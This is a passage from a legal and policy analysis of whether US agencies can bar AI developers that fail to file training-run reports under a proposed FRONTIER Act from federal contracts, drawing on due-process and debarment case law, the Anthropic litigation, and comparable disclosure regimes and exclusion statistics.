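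Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process a company is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Even in national security cases, the D.C. Circuit has usually required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the other side before acting, though urgency can justify acting first. It required this for an Iranian opposition group listed as a terrorist organisation, in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), and for a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms, in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014).

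An unfiled registration is rarely urgent, so the Commerce Department could write to the developer and wait 30 days with little harm. Ordinary debarment carries more legal risk here because the exclusion starts with the notice, before the company replies. However, in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could suspend a bidder without a hearing for up to about a month.

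A hearing would be useful if the developer disputed the size of the training run or its spending. Judge Lin thought that an early exchange would have cleared up the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models. But winning on procedure may not immediately restore the developer's eligibility. In the Hesai and Iranian cases, the court told the government to redo the process and left the listings in place in the meantime.

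### Debarment in fact

An agency may try to avoid these procedures by never choosing the developer, and it has a lot of freedom to do so. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private business, can generally decide whom it deals with and on what terms.

Courts have limited agencies' freedom to refuse contracts where the refusals add up to an undeclared ban. *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964) established that an agency cannot debar a company without published standards, notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. In *Art-Metal-USA v. Solomon* (1978), a federal judge found that the General Services Administration had in effect debarred a furniture maker by withholding contracts without using its debarment procedures. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), contracting officers had rejected a military dairy supplier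 for lack of integrity. The D.C. Circuit held that they should have told the company about the accusation in time for it to respond, even though they had made individual contract decisions and had not formally debarred it.

This is hard to prove, because losing one bid shows very little and an agency can usually point to price or quality. Anthropic had unusually good evidence, because the president and the defence secretary announced the ban on social media and agencies then wrote that they were obeying it. The agencies argued that they were only choosing between optional AI models, as part of "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin rejected this argument for the Treasury, State and six other civilian agencies that had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. But she ruled against Anthropic on the same claim against five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because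 the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

If the White House told all agencies in writing to avoid companies missing from the register, an unregistered developer could challenge the instruction as a debarment without procedure. If a Commerce official instead mentioned the missing form to a few colleagues and the developer then lost three bids, it would suspect the reason but might never prove it. An agency that gives its reason openly is therefore easier to sue, which unfortunately gives agencies an incentive to hide their reasons.

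### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment also protects contractors who criticise the government. In the leading case, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier lost his county contract after criticising the commissioners who awarded it. The Supreme Court gave contractors much the same protection as public employees have under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials also cannot punish speech indirectly by pressing private companies to cut ties with the speaker.

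Judge Lin thought the *Pickering* balance did not apply to Anthropic, because a ban reaching private dealings exercised government power over the public and went far beyond managing a contract. She held that Anthropic would win with or without it. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion.

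The unregistered developer's claim would depend on the link between its lobbying and its exclusion. If it had spent a year lobbying against the FRONTIER Act, and officials excluded it but not four other companies that had also failed to register, it would have a good case. If all five lost their eligibility on the same day after the same warning, its lobbying would hardly matter.

In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the government's policy for prosecuting men who had not registered for the military draft. At that stage the government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. As a result, most of them were vocal opponents, including David Wayte, who had written to the president and other officials to say that he would not register. The government had also warned them and given them extra time to register. The Court found that it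 had acted in spite of their protests, not because of them. A developer that publicly refuses to register in protest could expect the same result.

Officials can still lose a sound case because of what they say. If an official called a developer arrogant or unpatriotic on social media and then excluded it for a missing form, the developer would have the kind of evidence that persuaded Judge Lin. The D.C. Circuit disregarded Hegseth's language, but another court might not.

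### Conditions on benefits and compelled disclosure

The developer might argue that the government cannot make it give up a constitutional right in exchange for a contract. The Supreme Court accepted that principle in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), even for benefits that nobody is entitled to. How far the principle reaches depends on the condition attached to the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to dictate what a group professed to believe.

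In contrast, *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) upheld the law that withholds federal funds from universities that exclude military recruiters. The Court reasoned that because Congress could have ordered universities to admit the recruiters, it could also make their funding depend on admitting them. The same reasoning would apply to AI reports, so if Congress may order a developer to register, it may refuse to buy from one that does not.

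The First Amendment may also limit Congress's power to order the report at all. It restricts laws that force people to speak, but courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require disclosing plain commercial facts. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) allowed a state to require lawyers' advertisements to include factual, uncontroversial information about fees. A training report is closer to the disclosures in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), where the D.C. Circuit held that large investment managers had to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares they held. The court treated confidential reports to a regulator as quite different from compelled public statements.

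Courts have been less tolerant of laws that make companies give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that companies assess how their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state rather than the public.

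Some of the FRONTIER Act's duties would therefore be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than others. Registration requires names, addresses and owners, so a challenge to it would probably fail. A notice giving the start date and computing power of a training run would also be factual. The quarterly summary of risks from internal use is more vulnerable, because the developer has to judge what counts as a risk and how serious it is. The government would still have a reasonable defence, because catastrophic risks such as the theft of model weights are much less tied to the content of speech than the categories in the California cases.

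A developer could also object that reporting would reveal its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim for compensation over data it had submitted knowing how the government might use it. A developer that files under clear published rules would be in a similar position.

### Regulating through procurement

If Congress does not act, a president might try to impose the duty by ordering agencies to buy only from companies that report their training runs. The Constitution does not give the president a general power to make such rules. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it.

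Presidents usually rely instead on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policies for economical and efficient government purchasing. The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had required companies with large contracts to follow wage and price guidelines that were otherwise voluntary. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order because it found a close enough link, or "nexus", between the order and lower costs for the government. It accepted a looser link in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), which upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices telling workers about their rights over union fees.

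Other courts have since demanded more. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They doubted that a purchasing law allowed the president to regulate the health of contractors' whole workforces. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order but vacated its decision after the mandate ended.

An order about AI reporting would be easiest to defend if it covered only the models that agencies buy. The link to procurement is weaker for a model still being trained for commercial customers, though the government would most like to know about those training runs. A president could argue that a supplier's hidden risks might interrupt its service to the government. That argument might succeed under *Kahn*, but a court following the vaccine cases would probably see the order as safety regulation imposed through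 contracts.

An order could also fail because it conflicts with another statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed the practice. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a $10,000 daily penalty for not registering, a developer could argue that a president who added debarment was changing the penalty Congress had chosen. States would face a similar problem. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was adding its own punishment to a federal scheme.

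The developer would have to frame its challenge carefully. Anthropic's only substantial defeat before Judge Lin was on its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. She relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which holds that a president who exceeds his statutory authority has not necessarily violated the Constitution, and noted that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing.

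### When a statute sets the sanction

Most of these arguments would be weaker if Congress made unregistered developers ineligible for contracts. The president would not have to show a link to efficient purchasing, because the power would come directly from Congress. A claim of de facto debarment would also fail, since the agencies would be openly following the law. Officials would not be judging the developer's character, so it would be harder to accuse them of acting on a grudge.

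If eligibility depended only on having a registration on file, the developer would also have fewer issues to raise at a hearing. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on a public register of sex offenders wanted a hearing to show that he was not dangerous. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to one, because the state listed people for their convictions, whether or not they were currently dangerous. Similarly, the developer could not demand a hearing about whether it was trustworthy, but it could still contest whether the law covered it and whether the government had lost its form.

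The closest precedent for these sanctions is *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research Group* (1984). Congress had denied federal student aid to young men who failed to register for the draft. Students argued that this was a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because students could regain eligibility at any time by registering late. They "carry the keys of their prison in their own pockets", it wrote. A developer that could restore its eligibility by filing a form would be in the same position.

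The analogy is imperfect, since student aid is a benefit, while a large company may depend on contracts for much of its income. Courts have long treated laws that bar people from their occupations as possible punishments. But in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld a law banning a single named company's products from federal systems because Congress had a genuine security reason. A rule covering every unregistered developer should be easier to defend than that ban. A fixed three-year exclusion for any late filing would be harder to defend, because the developer could not end it by complying.

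The developer could still challenge a duty to report opinions, or show that the Commerce Department enforced the rule only against its critics. The rule would also have to depend on something officials can check without much judgement, such as whether a registration is on file. If the statute instead excluded developers whose risk summaries were "inadequate", an official would have to decide what was adequate, and the developer could again demand a proper hearing, ask for the evidence and question the official's motives.

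## Has exclusion made companies file reports in other fields?

Several governments have made access to contracts or markets depend on disclosure. The strongest evidence that this works comes from the stock market. After the United States threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares, its inspectors gained full access to Chinese audit firms for the first time. There is much less evidence from public contracts, because agencies seldom count the bidders they turn away and two of the US rules never took effect.

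### A bar that ends when the company files

The US rule on veterans' employment reports is the closest existing model for barring unregistered AI developers from federal contracts. Any company that held a federal contract worth $200,000 or more in 2025 had to report by 30 September 2026, according to NT Lakis' *2026 VETS-4212 Filing Season Underway* (2026), a law firm's notice to employers. The report counts the protected veterans, including disabled and recently discharged veterans, that a company employs and has recently hired. The Department of Labor's *VETS-4212 Federal Contractor Reporting* tells contractors with none to report to file anyway and enter zeros.

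Congress added a sanction in 1998. Under section 1354 of title 31 of the US Code, an agency may not sign a covered contract with a company that owed the report for the previous fiscal year and did not submit it. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, in *Veterans Employment Opportunities Act of 1998* (1998), called the bar an "added incentive" to file on time. Unlike an ordinary debarment, the bar does not require an official to judge whether the company is trustworthy. According to the text in FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 1354*, it lifts on the day the company files.

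A bidder can easily fix a missing report, as a dispute over a cemetery wall shows. In December 2021 the Department of Veterans Affairs opened bids to renovate the wall, at Fort Sam Houston in Texas. The lowest bidder had listed its veterans' report in its table of contents but left it out of the bid. The contracting officer noticed while reading the bids aloud, and the company emailed the report before the bid opening ended. A rival protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal bids. GAO held in *Wichita Falls Tri-Tech, LLC* (2022) that the company could supply the report at any time before the award, because it concerned the bidder's eligibility and not the work it was offering to do.

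The rule is weaker at finding companies that have not filed. The Senate committee's version would have required the Labor Department to notify agencies about them. The law now requires a database of companies that have filed. This is easier to compile but harder to interpret, since a company may be missing because it broke the law or because it had no large contract the year before and did not have to file. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *22.1304 Procedures*, contracting officers "may" check the database, so they can rely on the company's word instead.

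The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *22.1302 Policy* also exempts commercial products and services from the bar, along with purchases below a threshold that is now generally $350,000. Section 1354 itself contains no such exemption. Under the regulation, a department could keep buying an ordinary commercial chatbot from a developer that had never filed a veterans' report.

It is hard to tell whether the bar has made more companies file. The Department of Labor estimated in 2024 that 21,000 companies would respond to the reporting requirement. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2022) put the number of contractors under the department's veterans' and other equal-employment rules at about 24,000. The two figures cover different groups, since some of those rules apply to much smaller contracts, so their ratio of nearly 90 per cent is only a rough guide to compliance. GAO also found that the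 department checks a relatively small sample of the contractors' 123,000 workplaces each year. There seems to be no available count of companies refused a contract under section 1354, or comparison of filing before and after 1998.

A similar bar would probably get an AI developer to register eventually, but not promptly. Suppose the unregistered developer from the earlier examples trained its model between January and April, bid for a federal contract in the summer and registered the day before the award in September. It would still get the contract, and the government would learn about the training five months after it finished. A company that won new contracts every few weeks could not wait as long.

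### California's conflict-minerals bar

California has a similar bar, but it depends on federal enforcement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. They must disclose each year whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups have profited from mining. In 2011 California passed SB 861, which bars companies that break this rule from some state contracts.

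An early version of the bill would apparently not have covered companies that filed nothing. The California Senate's April analysis, *SB 861* (2011), describes a bar on companies that had filed an "unreliable determination" or reported false information. The final law, reproduced in Public.law's *Public Contract Code section 10490*, covers any violation of the federal disclosure duty, but only after the SEC has obtained a final judgment or settlement, and only if the company has not already fixed the problem in a way the SEC accepts.

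The exclusion ends after three years, or sooner if the company corrects its filing. It covers only goods and services related to the products that brought the company under the federal rule. A manufacturer whose breach concerned its phones could still sell the state unrelated software.

The SEC is not known to have brought a case that would trigger California's bar. In 2017 its staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the rule's most demanding part, a detailed report on their supply chains. The bar has therefore probably never excluded anyone.

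California's conflict minerals law protects companies well against mistaken exclusion, because the SEC must act first and the company can still correct its filing. A state that wrote a similar bar for breaches of the FRONTIER Act would also have to wait for somebody to bring a case. It would be in a slightly better position than California, because its own attorney general could bring one under the bill, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the training run it concerned.

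### Two US rules that never took effect

President Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 tried to use contracts to enforce labour law. Bidders for contracts above $500,000 would have had to disclose any violations in the previous three years of fourteen federal labour laws and orders, or of equivalent state laws. Winners would have had to update the list every six months. Contracting officers, helped by a new labour adviser in each agency, would have decided whether a company's record showed a lack of integrity. A company with a poor record could have pointed to improvements or signed an agreement to comply in future.

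The regulation was due to start on 25 October 2016 with contracts of $50 million or more. Judge Marcia Crone blocked its disclosure requirements the day before. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016), she gave several reasons:

- Congress had already set the penalties for breaking the labour laws. Where it wanted debarment, it said so and required a final decision first.
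- Companies would have had to publish accusations they were still contesting, which probably breached the First Amendment.
- They could have lost contracts over those accusations without a hearing.
- The government had not shown that unproven accusations predicted poor work on federal contracts.

The judge's concern about unproven accusations was reasonable, but the accusations varied in quality. The National Labor Relations Board won 88 per cent of its cases before its own judges and board members in fiscal 2015. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, issued more than 3,000 findings of reasonable cause a year and took only about 150 to court. A rule limited to final decisions would have addressed much of the objection, but not the point about penalties Congress had already chosen.

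The government also estimated that the rule would cost contractors $458 million and agencies almost $16 million in its first year, and said it lacked the data to quantify the benefits. Congress had already refused to fund a new office that was supposed to train the agencies' labour advisers. In March 2017, before any appeal court had ruled on the injunction, Congress and President Trump cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which also prevents agencies from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation.

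Judge Crone relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision that struck down part of the federal conflict-minerals rule because it forced companies to "publicly condemn" themselves. Registering as an AI developer does not require that, but her argument about penalties would still apply if a president added a contract ban to the FRONTIER Act's fines.

The labour rule would also have been easier to enforce than an AI rule. Officials could have checked a bidder's list against their own files, because government agencies had issued many of the citations and complaints that companies had to disclose. Agencies have no such records of unreported training runs.

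The Biden administration's proposal on greenhouse gases failed because it took too long. In November 2022 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed that thousands of contractors publish their direct emissions and those from the energy they bought. Major contractors would also have had to set reduction targets, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Withdraws Proposed Mandatory Climate Disclosures for Federal Contractor Rule* (2025), a law firm's note. Officials would have presumed that contractors who did not comply were unfit for new contracts. A contractor could have rebutted that presumption by showing that the cause was beyond its control, documenting its efforts to comply and publicly promising to do so within a year.

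The agencies withdrew the proposal in January 2025, more than two years later and days before President Trump took office. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *GSA, DOD, and NASA Withdraw Proposed Rule Requiring GHG Disclosures* (2025) reports that the agencies had run out of time to finish the rule and that industry standards and other regulations were still changing. No contractor ever had to comply. BIS's 2024 proposal on AI training reports also never took effect. An agency that wants to link AI reporting to contracts may therefore need to start early in a president's term or have Congress put the requirement in a statute.

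### The British carbon plans

The UK government published a climate disclosure rule for its suppliers in June 2021 and began applying it at the end of September. Bidders for central government contracts worth more than £5 million a year had to publish a carbon reduction plan on their websites. The plan had to state the company's emissions and commit it to net zero in the UK by 2050, and a director or equivalent had to sign it off. The rule continued in revised form when a new procurement law took effect in February 2025.

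A bidder without an adequate plan fails at the selection stage, before officials compare prices. The bidder can publish an adequate plan and qualify for the next competition. Departments can leave out the requirement where it would be irrelevant or disproportionate to the contract.

The UK rule was easier to introduce than the US proposal because ministers could issue it as purchasing policy, without a long formal rulemaking. It also required less of suppliers, since a company could set its own path to net zero.

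The policy led companies to publish plans, because they could not win the largest contracts otherwise. But there seems to be no official count of bidders that failed because they had no plan, and a published plan does not prove that a company has cut its emissions. The government might similarly use a contract rule to collect a complete set of registration forms from AI developers and still learn little about how they train their models.

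The British system avoids one weakness of the US veterans' rule. Every bidder in a covered competition must submit a plan, so an official can tell from the bid whether one is missing. An AI version could require each bidder to submit either its registration number or a signed statement that it has no legal duty to register.

### Losing the quick way to raise money

Under US securities law, companies that file their reports late lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for registering new shares or bonds with the SEC, which companies must do before selling them to the public. Form S-3 is open to established companies and refers readers to the reports they have already filed. It lets them register securities in advance and sell them quickly when prices are good. A company that can't use it normally files the much longer Form S-1 and may wait weeks for SEC staff to review it.

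Under the form's long-standing conditions, a company must have filed its required reports on time for the previous twelve calendar months. A company that missed an early March deadline for its annual report could not use the short form for a new offering until 1 April of the following year. Filing late does not restore the privilege, but the company must still file the report before the twelve months of on-time filing can count. The company and its lawyers check the conditions themselves before an offering, and the SEC does not have to bring a case or make a decision.

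A company that notifies the SEC promptly can have 15 extra days for an annual report, or five for a quarterly one, and still count as on time. The SEC also lets companies keep using the short form if they are late with some urgent reports that require them to make difficult judgements quickly, such as the reports on serious cyberattacks that it has required since 2023.

That exemption is relevant to AI because a critical safety incident report under the FRONTIER Act would be due within 72 hours, while the developer was still working out what had happened. If companies could lose contracts over late reports, they might spend those hours arguing with their lawyers about whether an incident had occurred. Registration is a better trigger for exclusion because it happens once a year and requires little judgement.

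Companies have an obvious reason to protect their access to the short form, and many use the extensions. But late filing also worries investors, can breach loan agreements and can lead a stock exchange to remove a company's shares, so it is hard to say how much losing the form adds to the pressure to file on time. The loss matters mainly to companies that need to raise money soon. In 2021 the SEC fined eight companies between $25,000 and $50,000 each over extension notices that left out expected corrections to their accounts, and a delayed share sale could easily cost more than that.

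### The threatened ban on Chinese shares

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 targeted a different kind of missing information. Since 2002, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese authorities had prevented full inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, citing state secrets and national security.

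Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is blocking its inspections. The SEC then names the listed companies that use the affected auditors. It must ban US trading in the shares of any company it names two years in a row, a threshold Congress cut from three years in December 2022. The ban is meant to put pressure on the company's auditor and government, but it falls on the company, which may want to cooperate.

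The PCAOB decided in December 2021 that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022 and eventually named more than 170. In August the PCAOB signed an agreement with Chinese regulators, and from September to November its inspectors reviewed audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December it withdrew its 2021 decision, which stopped the countdown to trading bans before the SEC had imposed any.

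The inspections were useful. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it reviewed and in three of the four by PwC. Investors had relied on such audits for years without any independent US check.

China may also have had other reasons for changing its position. Chinese companies' share prices had fallen sharply, and Beijing wanted to reassure foreign investors. Some of the most sensitive companies were also leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced their withdrawal in August 2022. Still, the threat was probably the main reason, because years of negotiation had not produced full access and the agreement came within six months of the first companies being named.

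Companies could also escape exclusion on their own by switching to an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect, and some did. This made the threat fairer, since they did not have to wait for Beijing to change its policy.

### Which rules changed behaviour?

| Rule | Does exclusion follow automatically? | Can filing end it? | Result | Can officials see that a report is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
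| US veterans' reports | Yes, but officials need not check | Yes, the same day | No known figures on refusals or compliance | Partly, from a list of companies that filed |
| California conflict minerals | Only after an SEC judgment or settlement | Yes, or it ends after three years | No known use | Often not |
| Fair Pay order | No, an official would have decided | No, the company might have had to improve its record | A court blocked it and Congress cancelled it | Often, from the government's own files |
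| US emissions proposal | Officials would have presumed the company unfit | Yes | Agencies withdrew it | Yes, since federal sales determined who had to report |
| UK carbon plans | Yes, where the contract requires a plan | Yes, for the next competition | Suppliers published plans, but no count of failed bids is known | Yes, every bidder owes a plan |
| Short-form registration | Yes | No, it takes a year of timely reports | Applied routinely, but its separate effect is unclear | Yes, deadlines are public |
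| Chinese audit firms | Yes, after repeated findings | Yes, by allowing inspection or changing auditor | Inspectors gained access and no ban followed | Yes, inspectors know when they cannot get in |

The Chinese case produced the clearest change, but it also had the highest stakes, because companies faced losing their US investors. That is much more serious than losing a contract to repair a cemetery wall. They had a fixed period to find a solution, and Congress had left the SEC no discretion to spare them once it ran out. The length of the warning was important too. ZTE's suppliers had to stop supplying it at once in 2018, and President Trump moved to reverse the order within a month. Chinese companies had years to find a solution, so the US government never had to deal with the consequences of an actual ban.

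A bar that a company can end by filing is fair but does little to encourage punctuality. The short-form rule encourages punctuality but is unfair, because a company that is one day late gets the same penalty as one that is a month late. An AI law could combine the two by lifting a bar when the developer files and imposing a fixed period of exclusion only on developers that had ignored a written warning. The student-aid case suggests that the fixed period would be harder to defend in court.

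### Would the government notice a missing AI report?

The SEC knows which companies must file an annual report and when, so it can spot a missing one the next day. AI registration under the FRONTIER Act would come fairly close to that, because few companies would meet the bill's revenue and spending tests and the Commerce Department could write to each one. The department might still be unsure whether a company had started a training run above 10^26 operations, since a company can spend a billion dollars on smaller models, chatbots and staff.

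Notice of individual training runs would be much harder to check, because a registered developer could report one run and hide another. The conflict-minerals rule has a similar weakness, since often only the manufacturer knows what its products contain and where the metal came from. California's contract bar for breaking that rule is the only exclusion here with no known use. The difficulty of checking may be part of the reason, but the SEC's reluctance to enforce the rule is probably more important.

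Zero returns like those in the veterans' rule could help. If every large developer had to report each quarter which frontier runs it had started, or that it had started none, an agency could see immediately who had not answered. A developer that wanted to hide a run would then have to lie, which most companies would find harder to justify to their lawyers and staff than not filing. But the government would not know the report was false until an employee, a cloud provider or an outside verifier contradicted it.

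The law on Chinese auditors suggests a way around this. It punishes blocked inspections rather than hidden accounting problems, so the US government could act without knowing what was in the files. If Congress barred very large developers from federal contracts for refusing access to the FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers, officials would not have to discover a secret training run first. This would not work for smaller developers, because the bill does not provide verifiers for them.

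## Are large companies excluded in practice, and does it hurt them?

Making contracts depend on filing works only if companies believe that the government will exclude those that don't file. Critics of US procurement argue that some contractors are "too big to debar", a phrase that covers two problems. Agencies may be unwilling to exclude one of their main suppliers, and a company with plenty of other customers may lose little if they do.

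The best-known evidence comes from the stock market. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) used press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military purchasing to measure each company's "abnormal return", the change in its share price beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. If the market rose by 1 per cent on the news and the contractor's shares fell by 2 per cent, the abnormal return would be about minus 3 per cent. This is an estimate of what investors expect the affair to cost the company, including fines, lost contracts and a damaged reputation.

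Share prices fell significantly on average, but much less for the hundred largest defence contractors than for the rest, even after adjusting for company size, the nature of the fraud and whether the company had been caught before. The top hundred saw negligible changes in share value and government revenue. Contractors outside the top hundred lost market value and then government revenue, and the effects on them varied with how much they relied on government contracts.

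Because the economists controlled for size, their result reflects a company's importance to the Pentagon rather than its size. A huge AI company that sells very little to the military might get no such protection. The study also cannot separate the effects of suspension from those of an investigation or indictment, and it covers fraud against the government, which is much more serious than failing to file a report.

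Bribery abroad seems to cost companies even less. *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) used enforcement actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials. It found that the projects companies won with bribes were valuable even after allowing for the expected penalties. Companies that were caught ended up, on average, no worse off than if they had never taken the project, and the damage to their reputation was negligible.

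Exclusion can badly hurt smaller companies. The economist Christiane Szerman studied Brazilian companies that lost access to public contracts during an anti-corruption campaign (*The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment*, 2023). They shed many jobs and were more likely to close, and their workers' earnings fell. There seems to be much less research on whether excluded companies behave better afterwards.

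### Who gets excluded?

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee publishes the official US figures in its *Section 873 Report to Congress*, which usually appears late. The fiscal 2023 report came out on December 31, 2024.

| Agency, fiscal 2023 | Suspensions | Proposed debarments | Debarments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Security | 2 | 364 | 315 |
| Defense | 96 | 283 | 211 |
| General Services Administration | 0 | 30 | 16 |
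| Energy | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Commerce | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All agencies in the report | 423 | 1,165 | 1,009 |

These are counts of decisions, not companies. If an agency suspends a company, proposes to debar it and then debars it, the committee counts three actions. The totals also include individuals and recipients of grants and loans. They leave out exclusions that a statute imposes automatically, such as those under the rule on veterans' employment reports.

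The committee does not publish the size of the companies either. David Robbins, a lawyer and former acting debarring official for the Air Force, looked up excluded companies in business databases to find their size. His *A Deep Dive Into FY 2016 Suspension, Debarment Stats* (2016) found that small businesses made up at least 90 per cent of the US companies of known size that the Defense Department excluded in fiscal 2016, and 84 per cent of those that the General Services Administration excluded. Nearly 80 per cent of all the exclusions he counted were of individuals.

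Most excluded companies are small, but that may not be because officials favour large ones. Most companies that sell to the government are small, so officials who treated all companies alike would still exclude mostly small ones. To show favouritism, a researcher would have to compare large and small companies that had done similar things, as the 1999 stock-market study partly did.

Exclusions have also become rarer. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), both former debarring officials, called the fiscal 2025 level "shockingly low" in *Suspension And Debarment*. Jenner & Block's *Suspension And Debarment* counts 258 across the agencies the series follows, down from 415 the year before and the lowest in ten years. *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* (Ouellette, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 258 were companies that looked like real government contractors. The equivalent figure for fiscal 2020 was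 316, according to *Suspension and Debarment* (Robbins, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2020).

The series has changed its methods slightly since then, and a single case can distort the number of companies. According to the fiscal 2023 edition of Law360's *Suspension and Debarment*, 48 of the 62 companies the Navy excluded that year belonged to one group, Glenn Marine, which was at the centre of a bribery scandal. Still, a fall of about three quarters in five years is too large for these counting problems alone to explain.

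Robbins and Nguyen think that officials now often talk to a company before deciding whether to exclude it. The company describes how it has improved its controls, and the official decides that no exclusion is necessary. Large companies have an advantage in these talks because they can afford compliance departments and specialist lawyers, and many have learned to approach officials first. Large companies are also more work to exclude, and Robbins and colleagues mention the extra filings, lawyers and meetings.

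The committee's own figures do not fit this explanation very well. In fiscal 2023, agencies reported that only 37 companies and individuals had come forward first, about 42 per cent fewer than the year before. The agencies signed 47 administrative agreements, down by more than 70 per cent in two years. However, agencies reported these approaches voluntarily, so that count may miss many of them, and the explanation may fit later years better.

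Other evidence suggests that large contractors with bad records mostly keep their work. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by the watchdog group POGO, examined the 43 companies that received more than 45 per cent of federal contract money in fiscal 1999. Agencies had excluded only one of them since 1990, for five days. A later Pentagon report, described by the Federation of American Scientists (2019), found that more than $334 billion in contracts went between 2013 and 2017 to companies that had faced indictments, fines or convictions for fraud or had settled fraud cases. The report named only nine companies that the Pentagon had suspended or debarred.

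The $334 billion figure overstates the problem, because one small settlement can add all of a giant company's contracts to the total. But nine exclusions in five years is low, and the Pentagon has not seemed worried. The Nation's *The Pentagon Fraud Papers* quotes an earlier report to Congress in which the department called its existing remedies "sufficient".

Other countries also use exclusion sparingly. An OECD review of 427 foreign bribery cases found that only two had led to debarment from public contracts, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015). In Canada, the *Annual Report 2024-2025* of OSIC, the federal office that checks suppliers' integrity, records checks on 680,322 names and only seven administrative actions.

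One recent US action resembles a sanction for failing to report. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 companies from its 8(a) programme, which reserves some federal contracts for small businesses with disadvantaged owners, after they missed a deadline for handing over records. McAdams, Elling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*, present the suspensions as part of a wider increase in exclusions under the Trump administration. About a quarter of the programme's members lost access to its contracts at once, although they could still bid for other federal work. The agency knew which companies had not replied, and it didn't depend on any single company.

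### What happened to Boeing, BP and Pfizer?

Agencies do sometimes exclude large companies, but they usually find a way to limit the damage.

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's rocket units. Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of confidential documents from a rival, Lockheed Martin, during a competition to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed. The suspension lasted 20 months, longer than most, but it did not cover Boeing's aircraft and other defence work, and Boeing's total revenue rose in 2004. The Air Force waived the ban for some launches. Only Boeing and Lockheed could launch the largest military satellites at the time, and the Air Force wanted both to stay in business.

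IBM's suspension was much broader and much shorter. In March 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the company from new work across the whole government while it investigated IBM's conduct in bidding for an EPA contract. The agency lifted the suspension after about a week, under an agreement with IBM.

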